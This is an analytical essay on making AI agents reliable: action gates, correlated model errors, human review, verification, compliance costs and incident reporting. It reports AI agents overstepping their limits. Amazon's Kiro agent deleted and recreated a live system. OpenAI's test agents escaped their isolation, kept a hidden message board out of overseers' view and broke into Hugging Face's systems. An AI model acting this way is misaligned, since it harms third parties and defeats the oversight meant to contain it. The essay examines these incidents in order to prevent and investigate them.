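*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well gates do this. Six agents wrote up medical findings from the records of invented patients. Many cases included a misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter. The agents worked through every case with each of three sets of safeguards, for 1,638 attempts in total. An error counted as serious if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient's care.

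| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language model as checker | 13.2% |

The rules did stop some dangerous errors. In one case, a scan had revealed a blood clot in the lung that nobody had yet reported to the patient's doctors. The agent's draft listed a different finding as already communicated, which could have made it look as if the doctors knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from a different examination.

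Overall, though, the full set of safeguards prevented only about a third of serious errors, and the reduction from the rules alone was so small that it could be due to chance. When the records contained a misleading document, the agents opened it in 83% of attempts, whether or not they went on to make an error. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents misjudged the information rather than overlooked it. A gate for refunds might do better, since comparing two amounts of money is easier than interpreting a medical report, but the shop can't assume a figure of 90% without measuring it.

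Gates also stop correct actions. In the radiology study, 64% to 68% of the blocks were unnecessary. When errors are rare, most of even an accurate gate's blocks can be unnecessary. Suppose the refund gate stops 90 of the 100 wrong refunds and mistakenly stops 2% of the 9,900 requests that the agent handled correctly. Of its 288 blocks, 198 (69%) are unnecessary. The radiology agents could revise a blocked entry up to twice, and the researchers detected no fall in the share of tasks completed correctly. Unnecessary blocks are more of a burden if an employee has to deal with each one.

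Making actions reversible limits the damage from errors that get past the gate. Restoring a database undoes changes inside the shop's own systems, but it can't recover money that a customer has withdrawn. The shop could hold each refund for a day, although this helps only if someone finds the error that day. The agent's memory may also need correcting. If the agent has wrongly noted that a customer qualifies for a refund, cancelling the payment doesn't delete the note, and the agent may pay again next week.

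### When the gate makes the same mistakes

The estimate of 10 wrong refunds a month assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent of the agent's.

But suppose that 44 of the 100 wrong refunds come from an outdated policy page that the gate also uses. The gate approves all 44, and it misses about 6 of the other 56. About 50 wrong refunds now go through each month, at a cost of up to $25,000. A test that didn't include the outdated page would have missed the problem, because the gate still catches 90% of all other errors.

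Language models often share weaknesses in this way. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If two independent agents each failed 10% of the time, the figure would be about 5%. The second agent may have inherited some of its failures from the first one's mistakes. But giving it a different model reduced the link between their failures, which suggests that sharing a model was part of the cause. Choosing that model from a different company made no further detectable difference.

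Larger models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies made them. A model that marked other models' answers tended to overrate the less accurate ones, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

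Voting among several models therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including 14.1% on which the majority vote was wrong.

A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra answers. If the errors of n answers have an average correlation of ρ, the answers are worth only

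n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate rough quantities and found a correlation of 0.906 between repeated estimates from the same model. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, and at that level thirty estimates are worth about 1.7.

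Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models from different companies check agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, so a gate that uses a different model can sometimes catch many of the errors the first model misses. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) helps explain why results vary. Mixing models removes errors peculiar to one model, but not those that occur because a case is hard for all of them.

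For the refund agent, giving the gate different evidence probably matters more than giving it a different model. A short program that compares each refund with the original payment doesn't use the policy page, so an outdated page can't affect its result. The shop should also test the gate on wrong refunds that the agent has proposed, because errors that testers invent may be easier to spot.

### How well people catch errors

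A person may notice mistakes that every model makes, but asking someone to approve every refund is a poor use of their attention. Reviewing 10,000 requests a month at one minute each would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. Since the agent handles 99% of requests correctly, an employee who clicked "approve" without reading would almost always be right.

Many users stop reading approval prompts or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files. Some reports involved both problems.

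People who look carefully still miss errors. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants overlooked small but important errors when they read an ordinary record of an agent's steps. The researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that asked its reviewers whether the display helped would probably overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

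It also matters when users check an agent's work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) interviewed eight people about working with agents. Checking only at the end was not enough, and when something had gone wrong, participants usually went back through the agent's whole history to find out where. Most also said that being able to take over at any moment left them unsure when to look. Watching constantly would have solved that, but the agent would have saved them little time.

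A sensible compromise is to ask for approval only when a mistake would matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The shop might block refunds to unfamiliar accounts, allow refunds below $100, and have an employee review the larger ones. If 5% of requests need review and each review takes five minutes, the employee will spend about 42 hours a month on them. The shop can add requests with known errors to the queue to measure how many the employee catches.

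### Monitoring and correcting failures

Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, error messages and slow responses. A wrong refund produces none of these, because the payment system records it as a normal completed payment. Someone therefore has to check a sample of requests. If 50 of 10,000 requests each month lead to wrong refunds, a random sample of 200 contains one on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.

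Pan and colleagues also recommend watching for sequences of actions that look normal individually but don't fit the task. For example, an agent processing a single refund might need to open one customer's address, but probably not 500. The researchers want the response to grow with the danger, from keeping more detailed records to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the whole system.

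Recorded failures then go into a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). An employee reports a wrong refund, and an engineer traces it to the outdated policy page and removes the page. The team later checks whether such errors have become rarer. Factory repairs often involve replacing a part, while an agent may need a new prompt, a stricter gate or a retrained model, each of which requires retesting.

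Finding out whether a fix worked can take a long time. Suppose a fix lowers wrong refunds from 10 a month to 6. Counts this small easily vary by about three from month to month, so the shop would need about four months of data from before the fix and another four from after it to be reasonably sure of the improvement. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model.

Pan and colleagues admit that nobody has measured how much their recommended controls improve reliability in everyday use. Most of the supporting studies are preprints that used simulated tasks or faults the researchers introduced themselves. The case for the programme therefore rests mainly on its record in other fields and the plausibility of each step.

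### Can engineers verify an agent without a full specification?

Verification means comparing what a system does with what it should do. Critics object that this is impossible for many agents because nobody has written down what those agents should do. Mirto and colleagues use the term "specification mismatch" for this problem, which affects vague goals such as "act helpfully".

The usual reply is that engineers can specify an agent's limits even when they can't specify its task. Mirto and colleagues propose written limits on what an agent may do on its own, with software that enforces them while it runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. Their contracts contain hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies a contract if both of these are true:

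1. With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the whole session.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it is following drops below 1 − δ, it gets back to that level within k steps.

The refund agent's hard rules might forbid it from paying more than $500, refunding the same item twice or sending money to a new account. Its soft rules might require it to answer in the customer's language and explain each decision. With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two or more, it has three steps to get back to one or none.

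This reply works well for amounts, recipients and files, which a simple program can check, but less well for meaning. In the radiology study, fixed rules could check whether a cited report existed and was up to date. To check whether an agent had turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one, the researchers needed a language model, which can also misjudge the evidence.

Limits also don't make an agent useful. A refund agent that rejected every request would never break the hard rules above, but it would fail every customer who was owed money. The shop still has to measure how often customers get the right result, which requires people to decide what was right in a sample of cases.

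The objection fails for narrow agents whose worst actions are easy to describe, but it largely holds for general assistants. Any list of forbidden actions for a general assistant is likely to be incomplete, and allowing only listed actions would make the assistant less general.

### Does site reliability engineering already cover agents?

Some engineers accept these methods but doubt that agents need a new discipline. Companies that run large online services already practise site reliability engineering, which includes access control, gradual releases and rollback to earlier versions. A team also sets a service target, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. Once failures use up the budget, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

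The refund agent fits this system fairly well. With a 99.9% target, its budget is 10 wrong refunds a month. The gate that stops 90% of errors just meets the target, while the gate that stops half uses up the month's budget in six days. But a $5 mistake and a $500 mistake count equally against an error budget, and the team has to find the failures, and wrong refunds are harder to find than crashes.

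An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a practical test because few companies have more experience running online services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to the system for 13 hours. Amazon had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally have required for the changes. Employees also described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

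Amazon disputes much of this. It says the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Amazon also says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also told The Decoder that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

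This outage could apparently have been prevented without any new kind of safeguard. According to both accounts, somebody had access that was too broad, and Amazon responded by requiring a second engineer to review access to live systems. Limiting access and requiring a second review are standard measures in site reliability engineering. Amazon also reviewed the outage through its Correction of Error process, which it has used for more than two decades and which resembles FRACAS.

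But Amazon already had the necessary methods and, if the press account is right, did not apply them to the agent. Treating an agent as an extension of the engineer assumes that the engineer chooses each action. When the agent chooses, it needs its own, narrower permissions, and a destructive step needs approval even if the engineer could have taken it alone. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't check this because neither account gives the number of changes engineers made with and without the tools.

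In a later dispute over outages in Amazon's online shop, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the document. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Access control on the tool would not have helped, because it only gave advice and an authorised engineer acted on it. It would have been useful to check the age of the source and to limit how much damage one engineer's mistake could do. Site reliability engineers have long limited such damage, but they are less used to checking the documents behind a tool's advice.

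## Cost, innovation and the timing of standards

Testing, action gates and human review cost money and take time, even when they work. Opponents of standards for agents raise four objections. They argue that compliance may be too expensive, that it may delay products and drive out small firms, that people may not yet know enough to write good rules, and that regulators may compare agents with perfection instead of with the people who do the work now. Each objection depends on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

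### What compliance costs

Some of the most specific cost figures come from medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 companies, most of them young, about what they spent dealing with the FDA. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects estimates from other fields.

| Rules | Estimated cost | Who produced the estimate |
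|---|---|---|
| US review of moderate-risk devices | $24 million on average | The companies surveyed |
| US approval of high-risk devices | $75 million on average | The companies surveyed |
| California's consumer privacy law | About $55 billion for all companies to comply initially | An assessment for the state of California |
| Financial-crime rules in the US and Canada | $61 billion a year | A company that sells compliance tools |
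| All regulation, average US firm | 1.34% of labour costs | Academic economists |

Several of these estimates come from device makers who want lighter rules or from a company that sells ways to reduce the burden, and both have an interest in a high number.

Few of the figures apply to agents. Makers of high-risk devices usually have to pay for clinical trials, which most agents don't need. The average for all firms gives a better sense of scale. At that rate, a company with a $10 million payroll would spend about $134,000 a year on all its regulatory work. Any total for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act is still largely a forecast, because the EU has postponed some of the act's most demanding requirements until 2027 and 2028, according to CEPA, a think tank.

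The cost of testing an agent depends mostly on how often the product changes and who marks the results. Suppose each test run uses $2 of computing, and someone paid $50 an hour takes six minutes to mark it. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which cost $21,000, more than two-thirds of it for marking. If the supplier replaces the model six times a year and the company repeats the whole test each time, the annual bill is $126,000. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes ten times as many runs and would cost $1.26 million a year.

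Investigating a serious failure can cost more than testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Depp notes in *Certified Uncertain* that the independent inquiry took six days on site and about $400,000 in donated computing credits, but produced only preliminary answers. Few companies will need an inquiry on that scale, but requiring one after every incident would be very expensive.

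The direct-cost objection is therefore strong against a single demanding standard for all agents, but weak if requirements rise with the damage an agent can do. A company whose agent can lose at most $20 at a time would then need to provide little evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Delay and small firms

Approval can also take so long that companies give up on a product or never start it. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied US approvals of high-risk medical devices. The first company in a new product category waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than the company that followed it. Fierce Biotech, reporting on the study, put the cost of the extra wait at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market, and said the wait deterred smaller companies.

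A delay that long would hurt an AI company more than a device maker. METR's November 2026 update suggested that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an agent delayed by 7.2 months would be two doublings behind when it reached customers.

But Stern also looked for the cause of the delay, and the findings partly support standards. The novelty of the technology made little difference, whereas approval became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. An earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, found that later products were approved about 40% faster once the application requirements were clearer. Pioneers apparently lost much of their time because neither they nor the FDA knew what evidence would be enough. A published standard for agents could shorten that kind of delay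 if some authority were already reviewing them, but introducing review where none exists adds a delay.

Rogers provides the best evidence on what happens when a regulator relaxes its requirements. He compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that did not move. Twelve types, including soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, which usually spares manufacturers clinical trials. Patent filings and new device submissions then rose by at least 140% relative to the comparison groups. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with little experience of the FDA, compared with 50% among the most experienced.

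The number of companies submitting their first device of any kind rose from one per device type every ten years to about seven. This 600% increase started from a small base, but the pattern is consistent and supports the claim that heavy review protects established firms.

Other device types moved from Class II to Class I, where companies generally only have to register their facilities. Rogers used a language model to match these devices to medical procedures and found that prices for those procedures fell by 32%. When human coders did the matching instead, the fall was only about 13%.

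Lighter review did not clearly make devices more dangerous. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler discussed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* and called the injury results for this group mixed and somewhat noisy. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by more than 60%.

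Exposure to lawsuits may explain the improvement in the second group. Manufacturers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had followed FDA rules. When their devices moved to Class I, they lost that defence, so injuries cost them more. Rogers found that safety improved most at large companies, which have assets that victims can claim. In a later round of deregulation, in 2015, manufacturers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve. This suggests that the earlier improvement came from legal liability and not from removing the review itself.

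These results don't show that agents can do without review. The FDA chose devices that it already considered low-risk for their class, and it had decades of experience with many of them. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II tends to be safe once a device type is about 30 years old, and a move from Class II to Class I after about 63 years. Age is a poor measure of maturity for software, since a popular agent can complete more tasks in a week than some devices do in a decade. Maturity depends on whether engineers know how a product fails, and they are still learning how agents with access to live systems fail.

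Compliance also burdens small firms more because many of its costs are fixed. The $126,000 testing bill would take almost 13% of a company's revenue if it earns $1 million a year, but about 0.01% if it earns $1 billion. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research on the EU's data protection law, GDPR, which found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared as a result, and that the value consumers got from the app market also fell by about a third. The research doesn't measure what people gained in privacy, but it shows that a general rule can remove many small products at once.

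Some AI laws try to spare small firms by covering only models trained with huge amounts of computing power. This wouldn't work well for agents, because a two-person company can build an agent on somebody else's model and give it permission to delete a customer's records. It would make more sense to exempt agents whose permissions are harmless, whatever the size of the company.

### Whether it is too early to write standards

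Depp mainly objects that officials would write rules before anyone knew what good rules looked like. He wrote his essay for the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal advocacy group in Washington, and calls his approach "applied Austrian economics", after a school of economists who distrust central planning.

His argument starts from Friedrich Hayek's view that much useful knowledge is scattered among many people and appears only as they deal with their own circumstances. A laboratory can test an agent on a defined task, but it can't foresee every way a bank, a hospital or a farmer will connect the agent to local data and tools. Competing companies also invent safeguards that no official would have thought of. If a law prescribes today's best methods, companies have less reason to look for better ones.

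Depp adds that mistakes in the rules would tend to favour large developers, which can afford specialist lawyers and send experts to the committees that write standards. They may therefore welcome requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. He also worries that customers would take a government certificate as a guarantee, and that its holder could use it as a defence against claims from people the product had harmed.

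He wants developers to prepare an assurance case instead of obtaining a licence. An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Customers, auditors and insurers could challenge it. Developers would give agents only the permissions they need, keep records, and test again after material changes. The government would enforce contracts, punish fraud and support voluntary standards, but would not decide which general-purpose models may go on sale.

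Supporters of reliability engineering want much of this too. Pan and colleagues also recommend narrow permissions, retesting and documented evidence for a stated use. The disagreement is over whether such practices should be compulsory, and Depp's argument is much stronger against some compulsory rules than others. A law that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date, but one that required companies to log every action an agent takes on a live database would probably stay useful, because investigators will need to know what happened however agents work in future.

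When little is known about a technology, detailed rules are harder to write, but testing is more valuable because each test teaches people more. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing before sale. Testing delays products and raises the cost of entering the market, but it also shows doctors which products work. Grennan and Town weighed these effects using a model of the market. They could not distinguish American policy from the best possible one, and they concluded that the EU would have gained from more testing.

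Their main example was the coronary stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. According to their comments quoted in FDAnews' *FDA Device Regulations*, their model would support more testing for a device that offered the same benefit with more uncertainty, and less for one that offered a bigger improvement over existing treatments at the same risk. Agents may well be both more uncertain and more beneficial than stents, so we can't tell from the study how much testing they need. But the study does show that not knowing enough about a product is a poor reason to test it less.

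Grennan and Town were also puzzled that stent makers in Europe didn't do more testing voluntarily, since customers seemed to value certainty highly. This is a problem for Depp's view that customers and competition will push companies to produce evidence. A company that pays for a rigorous test may help its rivals, who also benefit from the knowledge, or get a result that hurts its own sales.

Scattered knowledge also helps others only if somebody shares it. The public learned how the agents had attacked Hugging Face partly because OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records. A company whose agent quietly deletes a customer's files has little reason to publish an account. A large customer may be able to challenge a supplier's assurance case, but the passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misled had no opportunity to do so.

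### Comparing agents with the people they replace

An agent that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the staff who did the job before. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that a standard should state an acceptable level of risk and measure it against what would happen without the AI. He quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which would compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver rather than with a world without road deaths.

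Suppose staff at an online shop handle 10,000 refund requests a month and get 2% wrong, while an agent would get 1% wrong. If a regulator required agents to get no more than 0.5% wrong, the shop would have to keep using its staff, and a rule meant to protect customers would leave them with 200 wrong decisions a month instead of 100.

The objection is sound, although aviation and device regulators don't demand perfection either. Relative standards have their own danger, as with DePuy's metal hip. If each new agent only had to match the last one, small declines could add up.

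A fair comparison also has to cover the cost of errors and whether they happen together, along with the error rate. The staff's errors might cost an average of $40 each, while the agent occasionally pays the same refund hundreds of times. An employee who misreads a new policy gets their own cases wrong until a colleague notices, but every copy of an agent may misread it the same way at the same time.

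Agents are cheap to run, so companies will use them for work that nobody did before. If an agent makes half as many errors per task as a person but handles ten times as many tasks, it makes five times as many errors in total. Whether that is worse depends on how useful the extra work is.

The data for such a comparison is often missing, as it was for Amazon's AI tools. A company that wants credit for replacing an error-prone process should have to measure that process first, using the same kinds of request and the same definition of an error.

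Even an agent that clearly outperforms people may be worth improving. If the refund agent makes 100 errors a month where staff made 200, and a cheap gate would stop 90 of the 100, the agent's lead over staff is no reason to leave out the gate. The human baseline helps to decide whether a company may use an agent, but whether the company should add another safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents.

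### Whether standards help companies sell agents

Some supporters say standards pay for themselves because customers buy more of a product they can trust. Ducouret and Iranfar make this case in *From regulation to innovation* (2025), an article for the World Economic Forum. They report that 77% of executives say uncertainty about regulation affects their decisions, and that 74% paused at least one AI project in the past year because of risk. They don't name the surveys, and Iranfar works for CertX, a certification company. Even if the figures are right, they show that executives are worried, not that a certificate would make them buy.

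The behaviour of AI companies is slightly better evidence. CEPA reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. No general law requires this, so they presumably expect the certificate to reassure customers. But the certificate covers a company's procedures and doesn't guarantee that its products give correct answers. CEPA also warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors they need.

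Standards have a more practical benefit, Yoo argues, because most AI products combine the work of several companies. One may train the model, another adapt it and a third offer it to customers, and each needs to know what the others have checked. Standards can define who does what, how data passes between the parts, and how one company can verify another's work. Without them, he argues, a single company would have to supply the whole system.

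The Replit deletion is a good example of what he has in mind. An agreed rule about who sets up a separate database for live data might have prevented the loss at very little cost. It would also have let customers compare platforms without reading all their documentation.

Yoo prefers voluntary standards because users can abandon bad ones, and he expects different industries to need different standards. He admits that voluntary standards can lead to a race to the bottom or serve the companies that write them. He is more optimistic that everyone in the supply chain wants the product to work well. His reason is that the company selling the final product bears most of the liability, but this holds only if victims can make that company pay.

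The strongest evidence is Grennan and Town's finding that device buyers learned something useful from testing. It suggests that a standard can increase adoption if it shows how well a product works, but a standard that certifies only paperwork is much less useful to buyers.

### When assurance is worth its price

Suppose a company's agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and has one serious failure in every 10,000, with an average loss of $50,000 per failure. The company can expect ten serious failures a year, costing $500,000 in total. If better testing and controls would halve the number of failures, they are worth up to $250,000 a year.

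Now suppose that outsiders, such as the company's customers, bear 80% of each loss and can't recover it.

| Each year | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the company | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $0 | $400,000 |
| Value to the company of halving failures | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Value to everyone of halving failures | $250,000 | $250,000 |

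If the assurance costs $150,000 a year, a company that bears the whole loss gains $100,000 by buying it. A company that bears only a fifth of the loss would lose $100,000, so it won't buy the assurance unless required to, even though outsiders would gain $200,000. This is the best economic argument for a compulsory standard. It applies to agents that can harm third parties, and much less to those that can harm only the business that chose them.

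Making the company pay for the harm would also solve the problem. Depp prefers existing laws on negligence, fraud and breach of contract, under which a victim usually has to prove that somebody was at fault. That can be difficult when the only record of the agent's actions belongs to the company. Lawsuits can also slow innovation. Depp cites a 2026 study by Galasso and Luo, which found that device makers introduced fewer products while defending themselves in court. The decline was temporary, and the lawsuits led companies to develop safer devices.

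Liability works badly against companies that can't pay. In this example, a startup with $200,000 in assets could compensate the victims of four failures, but it can expect ten a year. Rogers calls such firms partly "judgment-proof" and suggests that regulators require them to carry liability insurance.

The number of tasks matters as much as who bears the loss. Halving failures saves an average of $2.50 per task, so assurance that costs $150,000 a year is worth buying only if the agent handles more than 60,000 tasks a year. A small shop with 2,000 tasks a year would save $5,000, and forcing it to spend $150,000 would be wasteful even if outsiders bore the entire loss. But if the agent's supplier did the work once for 100 such shops, the shops would save $500,000 in total. The supplier can't do all the work, because each shop may grant the agent different permissions, but it can test the parts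 the shops share.

Delay can outweigh these gains. If the agent saves the company $8 per task compared with its staff, a three-month wait for approval costs $200,000. The assurance itself brings the first-year cost to $350,000, more than the $250,000 benefit. Assurance can still be a good investment if the company waits only once, but not if every new model requires another three-month wait.

All of this assumes that the assurance halves failures. With only ten failures a year, the company would need more than four years of records to be reasonably sure that it does. Companies that pooled their records could find out much sooner.

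### Rules that wait until AI can do the compliance work

Compliance may become cheaper as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, propose designing laws around this. A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. They call this condition an "automatability trigger".

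Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. To find out whether a model can do this, developers now rely heavily on human experts, which small companies may not be able to afford. Under the proposal, the law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test met these conditions:

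- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover.
- It misses no more than 1% of the models that the law does cover.
- Every affected company can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a clear summary that a person can review.

The percentages and prices are only illustrations. The trigger limits the cost for every company, whereas a threshold based on computing power only ensures that the companies paying it are rich. The trigger also gives developers reason to expect a market for tools that automate compliance.

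A similar rule for agents might take effect only once an AI system can mark test results as accurately as people do. If this cut the price of assurance in the example above from $150,000 to $30,000 a year, the agent would need to handle only 12,000 tasks to cover that price, instead of 60,000, and many more small companies could afford to comply.

Some costs would remain. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that AI can't shorten a compulsory waiting period or replace tests that need human participants. The accuracy figures also sound better than they are. If 1,000 models take the export test and only ten are dangerous, a 1% error rate leads to about ten correct warnings and ten false ones, and a person would have to review all twenty. An AI system that marks agents' work may also miss the same errors they do, so people would need to check its marks on a random sample of real tasks before relying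 on it.

The biggest risk of waiting is that harmful agents arrive before the tools for testing them, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. In the earlier example, each year of delay allows $250,000 in losses that assurance would have prevented, and outsiders bear $200,000 of that. A trigger therefore suits expensive requirements, such as repeating a large test for every new model. Keeping logs, limiting permissions and backing up data are already cheap, so there is little reason to delay requiring them.

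O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved tool, either with less frequent inspections or with legal protection from negligence suits. The legal protection looks unwise, since Rogers's findings suggest that medical devices became safer after their makers lost a similar protection. A legislature could require the tool and still let victims sue.

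## Incident reporting and independent investigation

Companies can learn from each other's failures only if they record and share what happened. An incident is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction leads to harm, and a near miss is one that could have led to harm but did not.

Incident reports help engineers find and fix causes, warn people who face the same danger, and let the public hold someone responsible. These aims can conflict. An employee who expects to be punished for a mistake has good reason not to report it, and then others can't learn from it. Aviation handles this by dividing these jobs among different organisations.

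### How aviation separates learning from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

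Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety incidents in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

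The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its own conclusions about the cause. It can demand records and decides what to examine. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts but don't control the report. The board cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and the FAA handles enforcement. People suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence.

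European law makes a similar distinction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, points out that EU aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", which avoids punishing people for honest mistakes. The paper argues that a legal duty to report is therefore compatible with lenient treatment of people who report.

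### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The test was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to login credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

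OpenAI's accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a running test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes it offline |
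| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with new restrictions |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

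Most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI before it made the connection, and it acted quickly afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Yet one team had seen agents using it in May, and staff had come across it again in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

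A near-miss report in May could have described much of the behaviour behind the July attack. Nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the people who repaired the system a reason to check whether agents could still exchange messages. On 6 July, OpenAI did report a flaw to the maker of the compromised software. Companies have long had routines for reporting software flaws, but OpenAI apparently had no equally good routine for reporting its agents' behaviour.

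First accounts of an incident are also provisional. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its unreleased model "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A reporting system should therefore provide for a short notice quickly and a fuller, corrected report later.

### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators saw during six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's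 systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

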